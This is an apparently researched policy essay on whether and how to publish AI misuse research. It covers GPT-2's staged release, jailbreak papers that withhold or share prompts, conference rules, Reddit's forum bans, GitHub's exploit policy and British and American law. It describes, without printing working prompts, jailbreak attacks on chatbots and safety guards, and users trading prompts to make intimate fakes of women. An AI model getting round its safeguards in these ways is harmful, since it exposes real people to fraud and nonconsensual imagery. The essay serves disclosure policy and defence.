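| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions; a simple detector |
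| August | 774 million | Report; template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

Between releases, four research institutions studied GPT-2 under private agreements. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. In November, OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

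### Two students and a full-size copy

By then a full-size copy had been public for more than two months. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, released it in August 2019. They adapted code that the Grover team had published, and *OpenGPT-2* estimates the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most test sets.

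They wanted to show that a delay would not work if it relied on copying being difficult. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, much less time than OpenAI was taking.

Most others who could copy the model did not release it. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his copy in about a week, according to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Solaiman and colleagues report that he intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown release was an example of Ovadya and Whittlestone's defector problem.

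Secrecy also made OpenAI's work harder to check. OpenAI's paper gave few details of how it had cleaned its training data, so the Brown team could not tell whether its own filters matched. The team tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers, without success. It published its own reconstruction of the data, which gained many new users after the chatbot boom began, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

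### The case for openness in 2019

Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, argued that withholding a generator protects nobody if an adversary can afford to build one. They put the cost of training their largest model at $25,000, plus $10,000 to gather the data. They also thought a generator was the best detector of its own output, so keeping generators private would leave "little recourse" against attacks. Even so, they waited several months before releasing the largest version to everyone.

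OpenAI's later work weakened the second argument. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector identified the full-size GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa detectors consistently outperformed those built from GPT-2 models of the same size. Training the detector required many samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the model.

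Someone who writes a persona prompt could likewise publish a few hundred chat transcripts, which would let detector developers work on the problem without the prompt itself. Transcripts are an imperfect substitute, because a deceiver can ask a chatbot to imitate them, and they don't show what happens when someone modifies the technique. For example, one of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% accuracy after GPT-2 was trained further to write Amazon reviews.

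Salesforce went further than Grover's developers by releasing CTRL, a model slightly larger than the full GPT-2, all at once in September 2019. Users could choose the style and subject of CTRL's text with short codes, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, at first called such models harmless and only later argued that their dangers were a reason for openness.

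Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, defended full release as part of normal science, which lets others repeat the work. As precautions, the team had outside experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, review the plan, and considered how people might misuse the model. It also published a code of conduct and an email address where users could describe what they were doing. But the code had no legal force, and Salesforce could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

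### Which predictions held

OpenAI was right that others could reproduce GPT-2, and they did so within six months. It also partly succeeded in limiting who would publish a copy, because most of the groups it knew of did not publish one. The critics who called the delay futile were right about at most its final three months.

Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums in 2019 for the misuse that OpenAI feared. They found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this interest to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's public refusal to release the model may have attracted some of the people it was worried about.

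That evidence has gaps, because the team could not see what criminal gangs or states did in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Nobody knows what people would have done with the full model if it had been available from February. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, since people also had little success with the versions that were public.

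The longer-term forecasts were more accurate. Solaiman and colleagues expected language models to take less skill to use over time and warned that an easy public interface could enable misuse by people with no skill. Chatbots now provide that interface, and much stronger models went unnoticed in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit.

OpenAI's forecast that text from larger models would be harder to detect has held only in part. Unaltered text from recent models is still easy for commercial detectors to recognise, but humanized text is not.

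GPT-2's staged release is a poor precedent for prompts. OpenAI could release a weaker version first and watch what people did with it, but a prompt has no smaller version. Delaying the full model also relied on a copy costing tens of thousands of dollars, while a hobbyist can often rebuild a prompt in an evening.

### What researchers hold back now

Researchers who attack current models have chosen several levels of disclosure between full secrecy and full publication, and which details they withhold matters more than how much they withhold.

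*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) offers a library of attack templates without the harmful requests that would go into them. Its researchers told OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic about their findings before submitting the paper. Leaving out the requests spares readers some ugly material, but a scammer already has a harmful request and lacks the template. To hinder the scammer, an author would have to withhold the templates.

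Other papers withhold the prompts that worked. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one AI model try to jailbreak three others in 15 conversations. Four attempts succeeded, including one that produced a phishing email in a bank's name. The paper publishes the code, the scores and the judges' reasoning, but researchers must request the exact prompts. It also describes in general terms the pretext that worked in each case. Three of the four successes came on the first attempt, which suggests that the pretext mattered more than the exact wording, though with so few conversations this is only a hint.

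*ADVERSA* also lists the model that wrote the prompts among its releases. *REPRO* (2026) similarly withholds its full collection of attacks but publishes the program, starting prompts and attack strategies so that others can generate their own. This stops novices from copying a finished prompt, but anyone who can run the program can still produce attacks. The paper's main defence, that simpler attack methods are already widely available, would also justify publishing the collection.

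*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), on hidden instructions that take control of AI agents, restricts access to its generator and its detector. Vetted researchers can request both. Restricting the detector makes it harder for attackers to practise against it, but also keeps it from companies that might install it.

Vetted sharing requires someone to do the vetting. OpenAI negotiated separately with each GPT-2 partner. Its agreement required progress reports every four weeks and a manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. It also left the partner with unlimited liability, which a small university might refuse. Solaiman and colleagues suggested approving researchers once for several models, as some genetic databases do, but warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. An author working alone may receive requests years later,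 after changing jobs. People trying to replicate the work may then get no reply, as happened to the Brown students.

A *cryptographic commitment* addresses a narrower worry, that an author might quietly change the withheld material. The author computes a hash of the archive, the short fingerprint that Bargury proposed for sharing malicious prompts, and publishes it. Anyone who later receives the archive can compute the hash again, and if a single character has changed, the two hashes will not match.

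*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) combines this with two levels of access. The public gets cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Peer reviewers and the affected companies can get the full transcripts, and a commitment lets them confirm that they all received the same files.

The fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the files, but not that the prompts worked or that the researchers scored the answers fairly. Publishing the fingerprint would help more people, since later readers could use it to check an archive released years afterwards. An author who withholds a single short prompt should add random characters before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess the wording and test the guess against the published value.

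### How often papers withhold or report

There appears to be no survey of jailbreak papers in general. The nearest is *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), whose 2026 version covers 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems, as security testers do with permission.

Half of the papers made the tool or its prompts public, with 39% releasing the code and another 11% printing the attack prompts. Only 7% reported withholding material or restricting access for security reasons. The remaining 43% didn't mention availability, so most of the non-disclosure may have been unrelated to safety.

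In nine papers, or 17%, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as an ordinary by-product of their work. The survey counts only what the papers contain, so some researchers may have told a developer without mentioning it. They were also studying break-ins, so they may have paid less attention to jailbreaks than specialists do.

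Papers that withheld their code and prompts were not more likely to help defenders in other ways. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 41% gave defenders at least general advice, compared with 26% of the 27 that released neither. The difference is only four papers, too few to show that openness encourages advice, but it suggests that editors and readers should check what a paper that withholds its prompts offers defenders instead.

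### When the prompt is the finding

The six levels reduce to two or three when a paper's whole finding is that a certain short prompt works, as with Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to concentrate on facts. A general description of the prompt is then nearly as useful to a deceiver as its exact wording.

Some researchers therefore publish everything. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack on five *guards*, separate programs that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Because the attack was simple and worked on all five, the researchers chose to document it, together with a partial defence. They had told the vendors the same month, and none had replied when they wrote the paper. If an attack can be described in one sentence, publishing even that description would let attackers start at once, so a longer embargo has to cover the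 finding as well.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) defends publishing prompts that help models find security flaws in WordPress plugins. The prompts use well-known structures and keywords, so the researchers expect them to give attackers little help and developers more. But if the prompts are that ordinary, developers could also write them themselves. The better reason to publish them is that other researchers can then repeat the test.

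Suppose an author spends 40 hours finding a persona prompt, and a reader who knows the general idea can write one nearly as good in two hours. Withholding the text delays each deceiver by two hours, and only until one of them posts a version. Researchers who want to check the finding lose the same two hours, and if their version fails, they won't know whether the finding was wrong or their prompt was worse. Jones and Bergen printed their prompt, so anyone can test the same words on a newer model.

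The two hours of work may now take two minutes, since GPT-5.2 wrote its own persona prompt for Segersven and Henttonen. Before publishing, authors can give a current chatbot the description they plan to publish, ask it for ten prompts, and test these against their own. If the rebuilt prompts do almost as well, withholding the original will protect almost nobody. If they do much worse, the exact wording contains something readers could not easily supply, and the author has a reason to share it only on request.

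When the rebuilt prompts work, the author has to either publish the text or not announce the finding. Silence makes sense if the prompt would do serious harm and no defender could use the warning. Otherwise the author can publish the prompt but avoid turning it into a tool, because a tool can reach people who would never have looked for the prompt, as Humanizer did through Hermes Agent.

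## Who enforces a publication norm: conferences, platforms and the law

An author who tests a prompt and finds that its exact wording matters may share it only on request, but another author can still publish it the next day. Enforcing a publication norm requires someone who can refuse to publish the work, take it down or punish the person who posted it. Developers can enforce their terms of use and bounty agreements only against people who have accepted them. Conferences, websites and courts can act against other people, though each reaches a different group.

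### Conferences and research organisations

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, the non-profit group that had reviewed Salesforce's plan to release CTRL, made six recommendations on publishing risky research. Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers and make it normal to discuss the work's possible consequences. Heads of research should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider how well authors have dealt with consequences when judging papers, and set up a separate review process based on risk.

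None of the six specifies which details an author should leave out. The Partnership also recognised that AI researchers, like people who write photorealism guides, often have nobody obvious to notify before they publish. It added that asking around for the right people can reveal that the technique exists.

The Partnership worried that separate organisations would make conflicting rules. In one of its hypothetical cases, a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference that requires all data to be public then rejects the paper.

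For its 2026 meeting, the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security, required authors to share their *artifacts*, such as code and data, when they submitted a paper, or explain in an appendix why they could not. USENIX accepts ethical concerns as a reason, for example when the artifacts include zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no patch yet. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, the organisers immediately reject even an accepted paper if its authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason.

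The ethics rules give authors more discretion. Authors must attest that they have considered the ethics of their research, and USENIX requires an appendix in the final paper that analyses the effects on everyone with a stake in the work, or justifies another approach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* gives the example of a company that studies flaws in widely used software. Such a company should consider its own customers, the people who maintain the software, and the possibility that attackers will use the published details. For the 2025 meeting, USENIX told authors that they had to act ethically but did not have to follow its guidelines precisely. For 2027, USENIX still requires the artifact-sharing appendix but only recommends the ethics one.

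A researcher who submits a persona prompt to USENIX Security risks a more definite penalty for withholding it than for publishing it. To withhold it, the researcher would have to persuade the organisers that the prompt resembles a zero-day exploit. Evidence that a chatbot could not rebuild an equally good prompt from a description would help.

USENIX also lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper. It released all embargoed papers for 2026 on 12 August, the first day of the conference. An embargo could give a developer some time to block a jailbreak, but because its end date is tied to the conference, it may end before the developer has finished.

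In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Authors now complete a checklist, and the organisers reject papers submitted without one. The checklist covers, among other things, whether authors have discussed possible harms and described any safeguards for releasing data or models at high risk of misuse. An honest "no" does not by itself lead to rejection. Reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers.

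The safeguards question in the NeurIPS checklist gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. A persona prompt is none of these, so its author could easily conclude that the question does not apply. NeurIPS also expects authors to disclose what others need to reproduce their results, which for a prompt usually means the text itself.

Asking authors to describe misuse could also create an attention hazard by giving criminals ideas. The Partnership suggested that authors might submit the discussion of risks privately with the paper, so that reviewers could read it but the conference would not publish it.

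Committees keep rejections confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often they turn down a paper because it would teach deception. The best-known withdrawal in security research was over how the researchers had treated people, not what the paper taught. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a free operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch them. The volunteers had not agreed to take part, and after they protested in April 2021, the researchers withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted it. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit drew the same objection.

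A conference can deny researchers credit for a paper, which matters far more to a doctoral student than to a hobbyist, but it cannot keep the paper off the internet. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt was online in 2025, before they published their full results in 2026. Research committees could therefore have the most influence before researchers post a preprint, so the Partnership's recommendation of earlier review inside laboratories may matter more than its advice to conferences.

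### Two bans on Reddit

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" described an algorithm that put one person's face on another's body in a video. Other users posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces, and in January 2018 someone released FakeApp, a program that made such videos far easier to produce. According to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), Reddit closed the r/deepfakes forum that February under its policy against involuntary pornography. Pornhub, Discord and Twitter had already announced similar bans.

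Forums for sharing tips on the software stayed up. Reddit was acting against videos that hurt identifiable women, and the same software could put a consenting actor's face into a comedy clip.

In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum mainly for exchanging ways around chatbots' safeguards. Some members used these techniques to make revealing pictures of women. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a thread, since deleted, where users traded prompts for getting sexual images out of Google's Gemini. Many of the pictures showed invented women, but WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for her to be shown in a bikini, and another user supplied the image.

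After WIRED alerted Reddit, the site's safety team removed the request and the fake. A spokesperson cited Reddit's ban on nonconsensual intimate media. Reddit closed the whole forum under a different rule, "don't break the site". The forum had more than 200,000 followers (229,000 by PiunikaWeb's count).

Reddit banned the forum under its rule against breaking the site, which makes it hard for other forums to learn from the ban. Citing a rule against intimate fakes would have shown their moderators what to remove. The rule Reddit chose covers interference with the site's normal use, and PiunikaWeb reports that members could only guess how jailbreaks had caused any. Some suspected that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. Even a forum that deleted every picture of a real woman could not know whether it was safe from a ban. PiunikaWeb adds that members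 received no warning, so they could not remove the harmful threads and keep the rest.

X changed its user terms at about the same time. The terms in force from 15 January 2026 forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and X can close the accounts of users who break them. It is less clear whether they cover someone who only posts a jailbreak for another company's chatbot. If they do, the change is important, because many jailbreakers announce their findings on X.

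### Where banned communities go

PiunikaWeb reported within hours of the Reddit ban that former members were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. This was an early impression without numbers. Reddit's earlier ban of r/deepfakes is more informative because its effects have had years to emerge. The website MrDeepFakes appeared in 2018 after that ban, became the best-known site for pornographic deepfakes, and stayed online until May 2025.

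Researchers have measured other bans on Reddit more carefully. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied two hateful forums that Reddit closed in 2015. More members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of the pro-Trump one showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move.

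Hate speech does its harm largely where people post it, but a prompt copied from Reddit works just as well after the forum has gone. The fall in newcomers is probably the more relevant finding, because novices gain most from a ready-made prompt and are least likely to follow a community to a private server. A ban may therefore reduce the extra capability people get from shared prompts, even if every experienced jailbreaker moves. It also makes the remaining activity harder for developers and journalists to watch, since WIRED, for example, could find the sari request because it was on a public forum.

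### GitHub's exploit policy

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft patched serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software, after attackers had begun breaking into customers' machines. About a week later, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted working exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that attackers were actively exploiting the flaws.

Security specialists disagreed about the removal. Tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch, so a working tool was dangerous. But GitHub hosted exploit code for many other companies' products, and critics suspected it of protecting its owner. GitHub had no clear written rule that outsiders could use to judge whether the suspicion was fair.

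GitHub invited comments on a draft policy and adopted the final version that June. The policy explicitly allows exploit code and other material with both defensive and harmful uses. Users may not use GitHub in an ongoing attack, for example by having malware download its components from the site. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict material to disrupt such an attack. It prefers to put the material behind a login, removes it only as a last resort, and lifts restrictions when it can. Project owners can appeal.

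GitHub's policy suits exploit code because attacks on a flaw eventually fade as customers install the patch. It would seldom apply to a deception technique, because a fraudster who copies a persona prompt from GitHub runs it on a chatbot elsewhere, and GitHub is no longer part of the deception. If GitHub restricted the prompt anyway, it would have difficulty deciding when to lift the restriction, since the fraudster's targets have no patch to install. GitHub's procedure would be easier to apply to deception techniques than its test for when to restrict content. A site that tells the owner which rule applies, tries a partial restriction first and hears appeals makes fewer lasting mistakes than one that closes a forum of 229,000 people without notice.

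### Britain's ban on possessing a manual

British law goes further than any of these websites by making it a crime to possess certain instructions. Older offences covered indecent images of children and the publication of obscene material, according to the *Serious Crime Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015). Section 69 of that Act added an offence of possessing any item that "contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually".

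Section 69 did not cover guides to making AI images of child abuse, although making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the 2015 definition excluded *pseudo-photographs*, images that look like photographs but are not. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, found a guide to producing them with a mainstream image model, which offenders were sharing widely on dark web forums. In May it found another, on training models with existing abuse images.

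Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by extending the offence to advice on creating child sexual abuse images. Section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland. Section 75 takes effect only when a minister brings it into force by regulations, and section 76 only when Scottish ministers do the same. The government's legislation website still listed both as not in force in late August 2026.

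Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused meant to make an image or help anyone else make one. In the Scottish version, printed in full in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the accused can escape conviction by proving one of three things:

- a legitimate reason for having the item;
- that they had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained;
- that someone sent it to them without being asked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

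The section 69 offence has the same defences. The maximum sentence is three years in prison under either law.

Under section 77 of the 2026 Act, people who run or moderate online services commit an offence only if they intend to facilitate child sexual exploitation or abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 72 makes it an offence, with a maximum of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images. According to the factsheet, this is aimed at AI models that offenders have optimised for the purpose, but "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a prompt written for that purpose could arguably count. The defences to section 72 cover certain public bodies and people who are preventing or investigating crime. There is no general defence of legitimate reason, so a reporter who kept such a prompt would have less protection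 than under section 75.

Britain has made it an offence to make or supply tools for creating intimate fakes of adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) guides police on these new offences, which cover so-called nudification tools. A short prompt for an ordinary chatbot fits the description of such a tool less easily than an app that undresses people in photographs.

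### American law and the publisher's intent

American courts protect most published instructions under the First Amendment, and the exceptions usually depend on what the publisher intended. The leading case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin sold by mail. The victims' relatives sued Paladin. To get an early ruling, the company conceded for argument's sake that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book.

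In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that, on the facts of the case, the First Amendment did not protect Paladin from the relatives' suit. The court saw little danger to ordinary publishers, because there would almost never be evidence that a news report was meant to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book. The case is a limited guide to prompts, because the relatives never had to prove that Paladin intended to help criminals. Paladin conceded it, which few people who post a jailbreak will do.

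Congress wrote a similar test into a criminal statute in 1999. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code makes it illegal to teach or distribute information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also illegal to teach a particular person while knowing that this person plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. For example, it is legal to publish a recipe in a chemistry textbook but illegal to send it to someone who has announced a plan to bomb a courthouse. Section 842(p) does not cover fraud or fake pictures, although someone who writes a prompt for a particular swindler may be guilty of helping with the fraud.

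In other cases, courts have considered whether a program counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each challenged export rules that restricted publishing encryption software online. An appeals court sided with Bernstein in 1999 but later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

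This protection is incomplete. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the publisher of a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. They did not need to find that the publisher wanted anyone to copy films.

A prompt is harder to divide this way, because the same English sentences inform a human reader and operate the model. If Congress banned tools for defeating AI safeguards, a court that followed *Corley* might uphold the ban as applied to jailbreaks. An ordinary persona prompt defeats no safeguard, and banning one would look much more like banning a description of a character, such as a shy young person who uses slang.

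### One prompt and three publishers

Suppose a researcher, a journalist and a hobbyist publish the same prompt, which gets a chatbot to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into an intimate fake. The researcher prints it in a paper's appendix. The journalist quotes it in an article about the chatbot's poor safeguards. The hobbyist posts it on a forum, where a user asks for help with a photograph of a colleague. The table applies the kinds of rule described above to each case, including two that would need new laws to cover this prompt.

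| Rule | Researcher | Journalist | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference policy like USENIX's | Must share the prompt or justify withholding it | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Website ban on intimate fakes | Unaffected without a picture | Unaffected without a picture | Loses any fake of the colleague; the prompt may stay up |
| Ban on jailbreak forums | Loses a place to study jailbreaks | Loses a source of stories | Has to post elsewhere |
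| Criminal law like section 842(p) | Safe unless the aim was to help offenders | Safe unless the aim was to help offenders | Guilty if they knowingly help with the colleague's picture |
| Criminal law like Britain's on manuals | Must prove a legitimate reason | Must prove a legitimate reason | Probably guilty |

A rule based on intent treats the three publishers most fairly, but it is weak against the hobbyist until a colleague asks for help using the jailbreak on a named person. Someone who posts a jailbreak to impress friends may not care what strangers do with it, and a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that they wanted anyone hurt. The prompt can spread for months before anyone makes such a request.

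A rule against harm, such as Reddit's ban on intimate fakes, does not restrict people whose writing hurts nobody. But it applies only once there is a victim, and the victim or a reporter often has to find the picture first.

A rule about the text lets police act on the manual without waiting for an image, but it also burdens readers. If the researcher's paper printed such a prompt, everyone who downloaded the paper would possess it, including developers' staff trying to block the prompt and lawyers acting for victims. They could probably prove a legitimate reason, but only after someone had accused them. A cautious university might tell its staff not to study the subject.

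Lawmakers accept the drawbacks of banning instructions for making child abuse images because nobody has a lawful use for them and the text itself makes their purpose clear. The same approach fails for most deception techniques, because a persona prompt reads the same whether a novelist or a scammer wrote it, and adults may consent to intimate pictures of themselves. A legislature could still ban text explicitly about faking a real person without consent, but an author could evade the ban by deleting the explicit wording.

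Under Britain's manuals offence, a website that stores its users' posts is not guilty if it did not know what an item contained and removes it promptly once it knows. Such a website has good reason to remove anything a complainant points to, since it risks prosecution by keeping a real manual and loses little by deleting a researcher's paper. If lawmakers used the same arrangement for prompts about adults, the website's complaints staff would make most publication decisions, and researchers would need a right of appeal like GitHub's to get their papers restored.
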